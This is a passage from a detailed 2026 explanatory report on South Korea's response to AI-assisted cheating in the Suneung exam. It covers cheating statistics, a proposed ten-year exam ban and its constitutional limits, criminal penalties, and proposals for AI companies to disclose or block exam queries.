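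The existing rules treat possession of a banned device as a minor offence, so a candidate who only kept one loses that year's result but can sit the next exam. A candidate who used it during the exam gets the one-year ban as well. The five suspects also faced possible criminal charges, and the ruling bloc wanted its ten-year ban to cover people like them.

### Signals, stored papers and the comparison with 2025

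The specialist proctors had recorded Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals at the test sites. After the exam, the education and science ministries planned to analyse these records and send suspicious cases to the police. At the first meeting of the government's task force on 20 November, Han said the analysis would find cheating that proctors had missed (Yi, 2026, *President calls for sweeping overhaul of national testing system*). Officials also planned to search for uploaded exam papers, as the President had ordered.

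A stored signal is harder to use than a live one, which a proctor can act on by walking towards the source and opening a bag. Weeks later, an investigator has only a record of a transmission in a building that held about 400 candidates, and needs other evidence to connect it with one of them, such as a witness or an upload at the same time.

The inquiry also covered the November 2025 exam. The ministry asked education offices to keep that year's question papers and answer sheets until further notice, in case the police needed them as evidence, according to the Electronic Times. Those papers could support a case against someone investigators already suspected. The alerts and the 2026 signal records did not help with the earlier exam.

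By 25 November the ministry's count of smart-device cases had risen by one, to 112. 박 (2026), in *수능 스마트기기 부정행위 112건 적발...지난해보다 3.6배 늘어*, compared the ministry's figures with those for the previous exam:

| Type of violation | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smart devices | 31 | 112 |
| Other electronic devices | 53 | 51 |
| Writing answers after the end of a test | 102 | 127 |
| Breaking the answer-sheet rules in the fourth session | 74 | 127 |
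| Other, including disobeying a proctor | 19 | 57 |
| Total | 279 | 474 |

Smart-device cases rose to 3.6 times the previous figure, but the number of people bringing devices may have risen less, because the government had added a detection method that found 54 of the devices and thousands of people to look for the rest. Violations unrelated to electronics also rose, from 195 to 311, and this increase accounted for more than half of the total rise. Stricter supervision would produce both increases even if candidates behaved as they had the year before.

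The figures also leave out anyone who cheated without being detected. A rate of about one smart-device case per 4,900 candidates could mean that very few people cheated, or that more did so with equipment the alerts and scanners could not find. The President said on 20 November that conventional methods no longer seemed effective against cheating with AI and advanced devices.

For later exams, the ministry wants staff to search candidates at the entrance instead of at their desks, using metal detectors. It plans to develop radio detectors for test sites. It estimated that education offices would need about 40 billion won, or $30 million, for the equipment. It also promised proctors higher pay and support against unfair complaints and lawsuits.

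## A ten-year exam ban and expulsion from university

### The law in force in November 2026

Article 34 of the Higher Education Act, which governs how universities select students, also sets the penalty for cheating in the Suneung. The education minister voids the cheater's result and bars them from taking the test again for one year, starting the year after the exam. For minor violations, such as simply possessing a banned device, the candidate loses only that year's result.

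The ban runs from the year of the exam, so it can expire before the cheating is discovered. If investigators identify a cheat two years after the exam, they can still have the result voided, but the one-year ban has already run out. This gap in the law mattered because the ruling bloc was promising long investigations after the exam.

### From three years to ten

The government first planned a three-year ban, according to The Korea Herald's *Ruling party leader says will push for 10-year exam ban* (2026). When the article appeared at 11:30 on 17 November, Kim Min-seok was already calling for a ban of up to ten years.

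At 15:20 the same day, the daily Segye Ilbo reported in a news flash that the ban would rise to ten years, and the Prime Minister gave the same figure in an address that afternoon. The government had adopted the party's figure within a few hours, more than tripling its own proposal.

### When a cheat could sit the exam again

Like the old law, the bill that resulted from these promises counts the ban from the year after the exam. The table applies each rule to a candidate whom proctors caught at age 18 in November 2026. It assumes that the three-year plan would have used the same starting point.

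| Rule | Exams missed | Next possible exam | Age then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law, minor violation | None | November 2027 | 19 |
| Existing law, one-year ban | 2027 | November 2028 | 20 |
| Government's first plan, three years | 2027 to 2029 | November 2030 | 22 |
| Ten-year ban | 2027 to 2036 | November 2037 | 29 |

With a good result in November 2037, the candidate could start university in March 2038, eleven years later than classmates who went straight from school.

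The longer ban is also much less likely to expire before investigators discover the cheating. If they identified this candidate in December 2029, the one-year ban would have expired two years earlier, but the ten-year ban would still cover the seven exams from 2030 to 2036.

### Expulsion and cancelled admissions

The ruling bloc said on 18 November that it would write into law the expulsion of students whose cheating is discovered after they enter university, and restrict their readmission. Park Sung-joon did not say whether the restriction would cover one university or all of them, or how long it would last.

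The proposal covers both students who were admitted with a dishonest score and repeaters who were already enrolled and cheated while trying to move to a better university. Expulsion would take away a place that the first group gained by cheating. The repeaters had earned their existing place with an earlier score, so expelling them is an additional punishment and needs a stronger justification.

Universities could already remove the first group. Since 2020 the Higher Education Act has required them to cancel an admission that a student obtained with forged documents or by having someone else sit the exam. Universities also set conditions in their admission guidelines. The best-known case involved Cho Min, the daughter of the former Justice Minister Cho Kuk. Pusan National University cancelled her admission in 2022 because a court had found that a certificate in her application was false.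 Han's *Graduated Jomin... Korea University Also Announces 'Admission Cancellation' Late (Comprehensive)* reported that Korea University did the same, although she had already graduated. This left her high school diploma as her highest qualification.

Her case also shows why the difference between expulsion and cancelled admission matters. A university cannot expel a graduate, but it can cancel the original admission, which removes the basis for the degree. A law that provided only for expulsion would not cover anyone who graduated before investigators found them.

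Cancellation took Pusan National University about a year, even with a court ruling on the false certificate. According to Asia Economy, the university reported its investigation plan to the Education Ministry in March 2021 and reached a preliminary decision that August. It then held the hearing that the Administrative Procedures Act requires, received the hearing officer's opinion and put the matter to a faculty meeting. For a student suspected of using AI, a university would probably wait until the ministry had voided the Suneung result, a decision the student could challenge in court.

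### The bill in the education committee

The Democratic Party lawmakers Han Jeong-ae and Baek Seung-ah were among the sponsors of bills to raise the ban to ten years. On 24 November the party's floor leader, Han Byung-do, promised to pass the change during the Assembly's regular session, inews24 reported. He also set up a task force of lawmakers under Ko Min-jung, the party's senior member on the education committee.

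Ko chaired the subcommittee that approved the bill on 30 November. The full education committee passed it on 2 December. Choi Eun-ok, by then acting education minister, addressed the committee after the vote, according to a photo caption in the regional daily Busan Ilbo.

The bill divides cheating into three tiers. inews24 gave the fullest account of them after the subcommittee vote:

| Conduct | Result | Ban |
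|---|---|---|
| Using a device to photograph or send questions or answers, or to exchange information needed for an answer; getting such information from AI | Void | Ten years |
| Sitting the exam for someone else; leaking, obtaining or using questions in advance | Void | Ten years |
| Simply possessing a communication device, and other existing forms of cheating | Void | One year |
| Minor violations, such as disobeying a proctor | Void | None |

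Whether a candidate falls into the top tier depends on what they did with a device. Of the five suspects from 19 November, the candidate in Seoul who photographed exam questions would fit it most easily, since taking the picture is enough. For the two who used phones in the toilet, investigators would have to show that they photographed, sent or received something relevant to the exam. In *AI 수능 부정 ‘10년 응시 제한’ 3주 내 입법해야 가능?*, 박 (2026) named proof of intent as one of the main problems facing the education authorities after the exam. Data stored on a device may settle the question, but only if investigators can access it.

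The middle tier may be harsher than the existing rules. inews24 described the one-year ban for possession as continuing the current penalty, but in November 2026 the ministry was treating possession as a minor violation with no ban. If the tiers apply as reported, a candidate who forgets a phone in a coat will miss the next exam as well. More than 100 people were in that position after 19 November, and they would miss the 2027 exam if this part of the bill also applied to them. The ministry could avoid this by continuing to class simple possession as minor, if the final text allows it.

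The bill also applies the cheating rules to the entrance exams that individual universities hold. It gives proctors a right to legal advice and representation if a candidate files a complaint or sues them over their response to cheating. Proctors who acted deliberately or with gross negligence do not get this help.

Neither inews24's list of the bill's contents nor The Korea Herald's account of the 2 December vote mentions expulsion. The committee seems to have moved ahead with the ban but not expulsion, so universities still had to rely on the existing cancellation clause and their own rules.

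The bill then went to the legislation and judiciary committee. As of 5 December there were no reports of a vote there or in plenary session. The regular session can last 100 days from 1 September, which left the party until 9 December to keep Han Byung-do's promise.

### Applying the ban to an exam already held

As reported, the bill takes effect from 19 November 2026, the date of the 2027 Suneung. Under another clause, the ten-year ban could also apply to cheating in earlier exams, including those of November 2024 and November 2025, if investigators discovered it on or after that date. The education committee left this clause for the legislation and judiciary committee to review.

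South Korea's General Act on Public Administration requires authorities to penalise people under the law in force when they broke the rule, unless a statute specifically provides otherwise. Without an explicit retroactive clause, the ministry could give people who cheated in November only the one-year ban.

The National Assembly can write such a clause, but the clause must comply with the constitution. Article 13 bars the state from prosecuting people for acts that were not crimes when they committed them, and from using retroactive laws to restrict political rights or take away property.

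An exam ban does not clearly fall under either. It is an administrative penalty, and sitting an exam is neither a political right nor property. But the Constitutional Court looks at a measure's effect as well as its name. In 2012 it allowed the state to put electronic monitors on sex offenders convicted before the monitoring law covered them, because it did not regard monitoring as criminal punishment. In 2017 it struck down the retroactive use of longer detention for people who had not paid their fines, because such detention takes away liberty much as a prison sentence does. An exam ban is closer to the monitoring case, since it does not involve detention.

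That leaves a broader principle, which the court derives from the rule of law. People must be able to rely on the law as it stands when they act. The court distinguishes two situations:

- **Genuine retroactivity:** A new law changes the consequences of events that were already complete. The court forbids this in principle and allows it only in exceptional cases.
- **Quasi-retroactivity:** A new law affects a situation that began earlier but is still going on, such as the pension of someone who is still working. The court generally allows this, after weighing the public interest against people's reasonable expectations.

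A candidate who cheated on 19 November had finished cheating by that evening, so a longer ban for it looks like genuine retroactivity. The ban punishes a past act, and its length depends on how serious that act was. The government would therefore have a weak argument if it replied that the ban concerns only future exams, for which a candidate's eligibility is still open.

The court may make an exception for a genuinely retroactive law if people could have expected it, if the earlier legal position was too unclear for anyone to rely on, if the loss is very small or if the public interest is overwhelming. In 2011 it upheld a law confiscating property that collaborators had received for helping Japan's colonial rule.

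The ruling bloc's best argument is that candidates could have expected the ten-year ban. Han Seong-sook and Kim Min-seok both announced it on 17 November, two days before the exam, and news outlets reported it widely. People who cheat also have little moral claim to a mild penalty. But if a public warning were enough, any government could escape the rule against retroactive laws by announcing a bill before passing it. The argument does not apply to the 2024 and 2025 exams, because nobody had announced a ten-year ban before them.

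The other grounds for applying the ban retroactively give it little support. The one-year penalty was clear, and nine additional years are a serious loss. Fair exams are an important public interest, but a law that starts with the November 2027 exam would protect future candidates just as well. Retroactive application would add a heavier penalty for a small number of people, perhaps only the five suspects and any others investigators find later.

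When reporters at the consultation asked about the constitution, Lee Hye-sook of the Education Ministry replied that a clear basis in statute, with a specific definition of who was covered, would considerably reduce the risk, according to inews24. Her answer concerns a different constitutional requirement, the Article 37 rule that the state may restrict rights only by statute. The Constitutional Court enforces this rule in exam cases. In 2012 it ruled against education offices that had barred people from retaking school equivalency exams they had already passed, because the offices had imposed the ban by public notice, without statutory authority.

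A precise statute would avoid that mistake, satisfy the General Act on Public Administration, and specify exactly whom officials should ban. But the Assembly would still be passing it after the exam. Lee said only that the risk would fall, which is about as much as her argument supports.

### Whether ten years would deter cheats

Kim Min-seok defended the ten-year ban mainly as a deterrent. He argued that it would in effect permanently bar cheaters from the exam, so students would not try to cheat.

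The tax accountant case is evidence against his view. The top scorer cheated despite the risk of a five-year ban, presumably because he did not expect to be caught. Criminologists have generally found that the chance of being caught deters people more than the severity of the penalty.

The expected number of missed exams is the chance of being caught multiplied by the length of the ban. If proctors catch 2% of cheats, a ten-year ban makes each cheat miss an average of 0.2 exams. A one-year ban has the same result if proctors catch 20%. These percentages are invented, because nobody knows how many cheats escaped. The higher detection rate would probably deter more cheating, since an 18-year-old is likely to care little about exams in the 2030s.

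The later years of the ban also matter less to most candidates than the first few. Someone who cannot sit the exam until age 22 will often have started work or found another route into education by then. Lengthening the ban from one year to three would therefore probably deter more cheating per added year than lengthening it from three to ten.

The exam of 19 November does not show whether the ten-year ban deters cheating. Five people apparently used devices despite two days of warnings about the ban, but the warnings may have stopped others. The government introduced searches, phone alerts and criminal threats at the same time, so the effect of the ban cannot be separated from theirs. It is also unclear how common cheating with AI was beforehand. On 18 November the nominee for national police chief said that police were investigating eight cases, none yet linked to the Suneung, according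 to a headline carried by 이데일리.

### Whether ten years is proportionate

Even a law that applies only to future exams must be proportionate. The Constitutional Court asks whether a restriction has a legitimate aim, whether it helps to achieve that aim, whether a milder measure would work as well and whether the benefit outweighs the harm to the person. Protecting the Suneung is clearly a legitimate aim, and a ban helps by keeping known cheats out of the exam room, but the last two questions are harder to answer.

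Supporters can argue that cheating harms other candidates. University places are limited, so a dishonest score can push out an honest candidate, who then has to wait a year. The bill is also much easier to defend than the original proposal because it reserves the ten-year ban for serious conduct instead of applying it to cheats in general.

However, most candidates are teenagers, and the exam affects their education and choice of occupation, both of which the constitution protects. Kim's own argument makes the ban harder to defend, because if ten years amounts to permanent exclusion, as he said, a court has to judge it as close to a lifetime penalty.

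The fixed length is another weakness. Kim had spoken of "up to" ten years, but the tiers in the bill appear to give every serious case the full ten. In 2016 the Constitutional Court struck down a ten-year ban on working in medical institutions for everyone convicted of a sex offence against an adult, because the ban did not take into account how dangerous each person was. The Assembly later let judges set a period of up to ten years in each case. Exam cheating is different, but the same objection applies if a candidate who photographed one question receives the same ban as the organiser of a cheating ring.

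The penalty also depends heavily on the method of cheating. Under the bill as reported, a candidate who asks an AI model for one answer would be banned for ten years, while a candidate who copies many answers from a neighbour would apparently fall under the existing forms of cheating and be banned for one year. Devices are harder to detect and can help on every question, which justifies a longer ban, but perhaps not one that is nine years longer.

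Japan's accountants have a more gradual scale. JICPA's *修了考査実施細則第16条に規定する受験禁止期間に関する処分基準* (2024) gives the penalties of the Japanese Institute of Certified Public Accountants for cheating in its final assessment:

- one year for conduct such as looking at another candidate's answers
- two years for using notes or information shown on a communication device
- three years for impersonation or organised cheating, such as contacting other people with a device

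The institute can lengthen or shorten these periods according to the circumstances, up to a maximum of three years. Its exam is for adults entering one profession, while the Suneung affects access to university as a whole. The Suneung needs at least as much protection, but a ban from it also limits a young person's future more.

### Criminal liability under existing law

Prosecutors did not have to wait for the Assembly. The Criminal Act contains two offences of obstruction, which President Lee Jae Myung cited in his warnings to cheats:

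| Offence | What it protects | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Obstruction of official duties by deception | The work of public officials | Five years in prison or a fine of 10 million won (about $7,500) |
| Obstruction of business | The work of other organisations and individuals | Five years in prison or a fine of 15 million won (about $11,000) |

Running the Suneung is an official duty of the Education Ministry, so the Prime Minister's package relied on the first offence. Prosecutors also used it after the November 2004 exam, in which groups of pupils in Gwangju sent each other answers by mobile phone.

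Deception requires more than breaking a rule. In cases about forbidden items in prisons, the Supreme Court held that a prisoner who breaks a rule while the guards are not looking does not commit this offence, because finding violations is the guards' job. A scheme that would defeat even a careful official can count as deception. By the same reasoning, a phone left in a bag would not be enough for a conviction, but a hidden camera used to supply a candidate with answers probably would be.

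Few offenders receive the maximum. In one admissions fraud case, a pharmacy professor at Sungkyunkwan University had graduate students produce research that her daughter used to enter Seoul National University's dental school. The professor received three and a half years in prison on charges that included obstruction of work, and the daughter received ten months, suspended for two years, according to Asia Economy. The Supreme Court upheld the judgment about seven years after the ministry investigated, Financial News (2026) reported. A first offender who cheated alone in the Suneung could expect a lighter sentence than the professor. Candidates under 19 also count as juveniles, and their cases can go to a family court.

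### The People Power Party's special act

The People Power Party announced its own plan on 17 November, the day before the consultation. Lim Lee-ja, its policy chief, and Lee In-seon, a member of the education committee, presented a special act on cheating in state exams. inews24 listed its main points:

- prison, with no option of a fine, for cheating with electronic or communication devices
- a ten-year ban from state exams
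- penalties for people who supply cheating equipment or act as brokers

The two parties therefore agreed on a ten-year ban, despite their disputes over the government's handling of the affair. On 23 November the opposition was still preparing further proposals and had not set a date for announcing them.

The opposition's ban may be wider than the ruling party's. The ruling party's Higher Education Act bill covers the Suneung and universities' own entrance exams. The opposition's special act would restrict access to "state exams", which could also bar a teenager who cheated in the Suneung from qualifying for a licensed profession. The final text would have to settle what "state exams" covers, and the broader reading would be much harder to justify as proportionate.

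Removing the fine would make the law stricter, mainly because convicted cheats could no longer end the matter by paying. Some could still avoid prison, because South Korean judges can suspend sentences of up to three years, as the daughter's sentence in the dental school case shows.

The penalties for suppliers and brokers are aimed at people who do not sit the exam and so are unaffected by an exam ban. Courts can already punish some of them under existing law. In June 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced a man to three years in prison for arranging 75 cases of impersonation in a Korean language test, according to Korean Law Demystified!'s *Broker Who Arranged 75 Instances of TOPIK Exam Impersonation Gets Three Years* (2026). Courts can also punish a supplier who knowingly helps a particular cheat. A separate offence would add most when someone markets equipment for cheating but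 prosecutors cannot identify the buyers. It would have to require that the supplier knew the equipment was for cheating, because miniature cameras and wireless earphones also have lawful uses.

The new prison penalties could apply only to future exams. Article 13 bars retroactive criminal punishment, so the Assembly can't apply the penalties to anyone who cheated on 19 November.

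## A legal duty for AI companies to hand over exam queries

The ten-year ban affects only cheats who are caught, and the proctors in the tax accountant exam had noticed nothing. The disclosure duty was meant to help investigators identify cheats after an exam. When someone sends a photo of an exam question to an online AI model, the company that runs the model may keep a record of the photo, the question and the answer. The company would have to hand over that record if the government asked.

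### Different versions of the proposal

Reporters disagreed on whether the ruling bloc had decided on such a law or was only considering one. Lim Ki-keun's promise to "actively consider and pursue" it fits the second account better, since he did not mention a date or a sponsor for a bill.

The reports also differ on what a company would hand over. Lim spoke of cases in which users had asked for answers, while Son wrote of the responses the AI had generated. A request shows only that someone tried to cheat, but investigators could compare a response with the candidate's answer sheet. The bill for the ten-year ban covers candidates who get exam information from AI, and a stored response would be the best proof that a candidate had done so.

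Son described a measure for this year's exam. President Lee Jae Myung wanted the duty to apply to later national qualification exams as well, according to the news agency Newsis.

Officials left open which authority could make a request, what penalty a company would face for refusing, and whether a judge would have to approve. The question of a judge's approval matters most for privacy. Investigators already need a court's permission to learn when and where a phone connected to the internet. If a ministry could demand chats without a judge's approval, they would have less protection than those connection records.

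### The four companies

On 17 November, Deputy Prime Minister and Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon said the help that global technology companies had promised in the Prime Minister's package covered only the Suneung, ZDNet Korea reported. He said the government also first had to identify the cheat whose records it wanted.

The next day, Park Sung-joon said the four companies were the ones people would normally expect, but he did not name them. Lim said the companies shared the view that nobody should use AI for illegal acts. Newsis mentioned Google and OpenAI as examples of companies whose help the government wanted, and Financial News discussed OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Neither outlet confirmed that these companies were among the four.

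Financial News and 한 quoted no company on the promise, so their accounts rely on statements from officials and the party. The government acknowledged that the talks had not settled everything, according to 채 (2026), in *[수능 D-2] 정부 "그 기록까지 뒤져서 AI 커닝 끝까지 추적*.

Officials did not publish the scope of the cooperation or explain how the companies would deliver data. Financial News pointed out that a company can agree to cooperate without agreeing to hand over a particular user's conversations. The company may only mean that it will answer a valid warrant promptly. That would help the police, but the disclosure duty would require much more.

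### The records that investigators could use

A search after the exam could draw on several kinds of record:

| Record | Who has it | What it can show | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet logs | Telecom operators | When a phone or other device went online, and through which internet address | At least three months |
| Base station records | Mobile operators | Roughly where a phone was | At least 12 months |
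| Wi-Fi logs | Schools and other network operators | Which device joined a network, and when | Varies |
| Chats | AI companies | Questions, pictures and answers | Depends on the company and the user's settings |
| Data on the device | The suspect | Photos, apps and chat history | Until someone deletes the data or disposes of the device |

Investigators have to show that a particular candidate had a device in the exam room and used it to get help with the exam paper, and no single record is likely to prove all of this.

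### Step 1: a tip or an odd score

Newsis reported that an inquiry would start from a tip, a complaint or something unusual in the marking results. The Education Ministry needs no new law to receive complaints or study the exam's results. The government did not plan to check every candidate's use of AI.

Scores are a weaker clue to cheating in the Suneung than in the tax accountant exam. Every year, some of the more than half a million candidates get nearly everything right, and many repeaters improve sharply. Tips can also be mistaken or malicious.

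Question papers can also provide evidence of cheating, because candidates usually write their working next to maths and science questions. A correct answer to a hard problem with no working beside it is suspicious, though not conclusive. Some papers from the exam of 13 November 2025 no longer exist. Jeong Seong-guk, a People Power Party lawmaker, said three education offices had told the education committee that papers had been shredded, inews24 reported. An official at one office estimated that schools had destroyed 60 to 70% of the papers.

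The schools may have done nothing wrong. They have to keep the papers for one year, so they could shred them from 13 November 2026, two days before the tax accountant candidate confessed. The ministry did not order them to keep the papers until 18 November.

### Step 2: a named suspect

Investigators have to trace a clue to a person, and then to that person's devices and accounts. The ministry can question a candidate, but it cannot search a phone or order an operator to release records. 서울신문 described the same problem in the tax accountant inquiry. Officials were rechecking the scores of people who had passed in the previous three to five years, but they needed a warrant to see a suspect's communication records unless the suspect consented, which a guilty candidate has little reason to do.

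The police can do more, because the Telecommunications Business Act lets them ask an operator for the name of a number's subscriber without going to court. But the subscriber may not be the user, since a candidate could have borrowed the phone or used one in someone else's name. Financial News noted that if the candidate has since got rid of the phone, it is even harder to show that it was ever in the exam room.

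The search is even harder if the candidate has outside help. A candidate could send a picture to a friend, who then asks the AI model from home. The account and internet connection would be the friend's, so investigators would need separate evidence that the two had been in contact.

### Step 3: telecom records

The Protection of Communications Secrets Act requires investigators to get a court's permission before obtaining communication records from an operator. These records include the time of a connection, the other party's number, internet logs and the location of the base station, but not the content of the communication. Such requests are common. In the second half of 2025, requests for phone numbers and internet addresses rose by 35% from a year earlier, according to ZDNet Korea.

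채 said the police could combine the records to check whether a suspect's phone had exchanged data through a base station near the test site during the exam and had connected to an AI service at the same time. A match would justify investigating further.

The records would not prove cheating, because they do not contain the question. A base station also serves the surrounding streets, where parents may be waiting with their own phones. And a phone accidentally left on in a bag can contact online services without anyone touching it.

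A phone without a SIM card has no number to look up but can still use Wi-Fi. Bae said the government could not block every wireless network around the test sites, including portable hotspots, and would check connection logs afterwards. Those logs usually identify a device rather than a person. Many recent phones also give each network a different, randomly generated identifier, so investigators may need the phone itself to match it to the logs.

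The police also have little time, because operators have to keep internet logs for only three months and may delete those from 19 November 2026 around 19 February 2027. Candidates normally get their results about three weeks after the exam, so if an odd score is the first clue, the police have roughly ten weeks to identify a suspect, persuade a court and reach the operator.

Operators had to keep internet logs from the November 2025 exam until February 2026. The police can no longer use those logs unless an operator kept them longer.

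### Step 4: a warrant for the chats

Investigators need a search and seizure warrant under the Criminal Procedure Act to read what a candidate asked an AI model. A prosecutor applies for the warrant, and a judge decides whether there are grounds to suspect a crime and whether the material is relevant. Breaking an exam rule is not a crime in itself, so the application would have to rely on one of the obstruction offences.

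The content of the queries could be very strong evidence. A photograph of a first-session question that reached an AI service at 09:15, while candidates were still working on that paper, would be hard to explain innocently. Financial News suggested that companies might have both the questions and the answers, depending on how long they keep them.

Bae said on 17 November that records of AI processing remain, but companies may not keep them for long. OpenAI's policy in 2025 was to erase a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days, with exceptions such as legal obligations. If it still had that policy in November 2026, a chat that a candidate deleted on the evening of the exam could be gone by 19 December, about a week after the results, and a warrant could not then recover it from the company. In 2025 Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months by default, though users could change the setting,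 and it kept temporary chats for up to 72 hours.

The account may also be in another person's name. Payment details, a linked phone number or other chats in the account can sometimes show who used it, but investigators have to read more of the account to check them. If the candidate used on-device AI, no provider has a record to search.

The police may be able to get the queries without going through the company by searching the suspect's phone. A June 2026 opinion article in Newspim described investigators opening a suspect's ChatGPT app before looking at text messages, because people ask an AI model franker questions than they ask a search engine. In 2017 the Supreme Court allowed investigators with a warrant to log in to a suspect's email account on a foreign server, using a password they had obtained lawfully. The same reasoning could apply to an AI account. These methods work only if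 the police find the phone or the password, and if the user has not deleted the chats.

### Step 5: a request to a head office abroad

A Korean warrant binds a company in South Korea. If a head office abroad controls the data, the company also has to follow that country's law. The US Stored Communications Act restricts what online services may disclose about their users' communications. Whether it covers AI chats is not fully settled, but a cautious company would assume it does.

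The usual solution is a request under the mutual legal assistance treaty between South Korea and the United States. Korean authorities send the case to the US Justice Department, which asks an American court to order the company to hand over the data. In 2013 a review group for President Barack Obama found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests. That is too slow for data kept for only 30 days unless the company preserves a copy, which it can do only after investigators identify the account.

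The disclosure duty would help most at this step. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act restricts what private companies may do with users' data, so a company that handed over a chat without a warrant could break the law. A statute could both permit and require the disclosure. Officials would also have someone in the country to contact, because the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative.

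But a Korean statute cannot override American restrictions on disclosure, so a company facing conflicting laws would probably still ask Korean authorities to use the treaty procedure. The duty would also be hard to enforce against a provider with no business in South Korea. Financial News reported that Chinese AI services were apparently not part of the cooperation, so a test-taker who knew this could use one of them to cheat.

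Investigators would still have to find a clue and connect a person with an account before the law could help. The chats would also still have to exist. Officials described a duty to hand over records but did not mention how long companies would have to keep them.

### Checking every exam image

Lee's order to find every exam paper uploaded to an AI service during the test reverses this procedure. Investigators would start without a suspect and trace the users from the images.

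Such a check could find people the ordinary method misses. A candidate who got an average score, hid the camera well and was never reported would still have sent a picture of the paper. The check would also detect a helper outside the test site. Starting from the images is a much better way to find out how common AI cheating is than waiting for tips.

But the President's order does not match what the companies had promised. Bae had described help in cases where the government could already identify the cheat. To carry out the order, a company would have to examine the pictures that all its users in South Korea sent during those hours, and perhaps those sent by users elsewhere, since a connection can be routed through another country.

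Software could do most of this by reading the text in each picture and comparing it with the exam papers, so no person would have to look at everyone's photographs. It would still make mistakes. If people uploaded two million pictures during the exam and the software wrongly flagged one in 50,000, it would flag 40 innocent users, eight times as many people as the ministry suspected of using a device on exam day. The upload and error figures are invented, but any search that covers a very large number of people to find a few has this problem.

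Some correct matches would be innocent too. The Korea Institute for Curriculum and Evaluation publishes the papers on exam day as the sessions finish, and teachers, cram schools and journalists immediately start working through them. Any of them may upload the first paper at 11:30, so the check would have to compare the time of each upload with the hours of that paper's session. The exam also draws heavily on textbooks from the state broadcaster EBS, so a younger pupil doing homework that day could upload a very similar question.

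The privacy issue is that material from people who have done nothing suspicious would be searched, including the medical results, contracts and family photographs they send to AI services. A search of one suspect's account can expose these too, but a judge must first find a reason for it, and the warrant limits what the police may take.

South Korean law already limits mass data collection. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled against a provision that let investigators collect the records of every phone that had used a particular base station. A journalist had complained after prosecutors used the provision to investigate alleged bribery at a political party's event he was covering. For many offences, investigators must now show that other methods would not work if they want to collect such records. The case concerned only connection records, which reveal far less than pictures do.

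As a compromise, the companies could run the comparison themselves and tell the police only that there was a match and when. The police could then ask a judge for a warrant for the matching account. This would limit what the government sees, although the companies would still be searching their users' pictures on its behalf. Officials had not said whether they were considering anything like this.

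### Blocking AI services during the exam

The government could also try to stop AI models from answering during the exam, which would leave less to investigate. Newsis reported that AI services in China block image uploads during the university entrance exam. In June 2025, for instance, chatbots from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot stopped analysing pictures during exam hours.

Park Jeong-hun, a People Power Party lawmaker on the education committee, made a similar proposal at a press conference on 18 November. He urged the government to ask Google and other large companies to stop their AI models from solving Suneung questions during the test. He also announced a bill to amend the Higher Education Act and make cooperation with AI companies compulsory, the Electronic Times reported.

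Bae had already explained that the government was not demanding this because it was difficult to ask global companies to adjust a model or build a filter for South Korea alone. His argument concerned bargaining power and cost more than whether blocking would work. Chinese regulators deal mainly with Chinese companies, and the large American chatbots do not officially operate in China. South Koreans use the American services widely, and their government had only two days to act.

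A filter for exam questions would also be hard to build. The questions are secret until the exam begins, so a company could list them in advance only if it received the papers early, which would create a new risk of leaks. It could instead refuse anything that looks like a test question, but that would affect pupils, teachers and university students across the country.

AI companies could switch off picture analysis for a day without knowing the exam questions. This would have interfered with the method in the tax accountant case, which relied on a camera. It would also take the function away from everyone else who uses it, including blind people who rely on AI to describe what is in front of them. Candidates could get around it by connecting through another country or by using a smaller service or on-device AI.

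Blocking has a clear advantage over disclosure because nobody has to read anyone's chats. It also protects honest candidates before marks are awarded, whereas a successful investigation may come long after a cheat has taken a university place. With a year to negotiate, the government could probably get further than it did in November 2026, at least on picture analysis.

### Signal jamming

Park Jeong-hun's second planned bill would amend the Radio Waves Act, which generally forbids interference with radio communications, to allow jamming at test sites. A jammer disconnects phones by transmitting noise on the frequencies they use.

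His party colleague Kim Jang-gyeom introduced a bill of this kind on 19 November, the day of the exam. Newspim reported that it would permit jamming equipment in rooms used for the Suneung and other state exams. Park Jeong-hun does not appear to have filed either of his own bills by early December.

The Education Ministry dropped the idea of jamming on 16 November, citing legal and technical limits, according to a headline in 서울신문. Bae said the next day that blocking signals was impossible with current technology. Jammers exist, so he presumably meant that the government could not confine the effect to 1,312 test sites. 채 explained that cutting the mobile network around a school would also cut off the neighbours and their emergency calls.

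Weak transmitters inside each room would reduce that problem, but the state would have to equip 21,009 rooms, and technicians would have to adjust the transmitters to each building's walls and windows. The cost would be easier to justify for a licensing exam at a few permanent centres.

Jamming would also conflict with the methods the government did use. A phone without a network connection does not receive emergency alerts, so it would stay silent in the candidate's bag. Noise on the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth frequencies would hide the signals the device specialists were looking for. Jamming prevents more cheating while it works, but it would leave fewer records to investigate afterwards.

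### Bills and requests since the exam

The Electronic Times reported that the search for uploaded exam papers was still a plan on 22 November. By 5 December, no outlet appears to have reported that a company had received a formal request or handed over any data. Some of this work could be happening unannounced, since the police do not usually publicise warrants in open cases.

The disclosure duty does not seem to have become a bill either. The Democratic Party's floor leader did not mention AI companies when he set out his plans on 24 November, according to inews24. Reports on the education committee's bill do not mention the duty. The party could still include it in the special act on AI cheating that Kim Min-seok promised.

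The science ministry was considering requiring telecom operators to keep internet logs for one year instead of three months, the Electronic Times reported on 30 November. The period is set in an enforcement decree of the Protection of Communications Secrets Act, and the cabinet can amend the decree without a vote in the National Assembly. This change would therefore be much quicker to make than the disclosure duty.

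A one-year retention period would give investigators time to wait for the results, follow up tips and go to court. It would have helped little with the inquiry into the November 2025 exam, because it would have ended on 13 November 2026, two days before the confession that led officials to look at that exam. To preserve the logs from 19 November 2026, the new rule would have to take effect by mid-February and cover records that operators already had.

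Critics told the newspaper that the change would burden operators with a large amount of personal data and increase the damage from a leak. Operators would keep every internet user's logs about four times as long, though almost none of those users had anything to do with an exam. One operator, SK Telecom, lost SIM data on about 23 million customers to hackers in a breach it discovered in April 2025. The longer period would apply only to telecom operators, so AI companies could keep deleting chats on their own schedules.

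## A reward for informants and task forces on all state exams

Investigators of AI cheating need a lead before they can use AI companies' records, because they must know whose records to request. President Lee Jae Myung wanted to pay people who knew about the cheating for such leads. At the consultation on 18 November, the ruling party promised only to consider his reward, and left wider changes to a task force and a party committee that did not exist yet.

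### From "up to" to "at least" 100 million won

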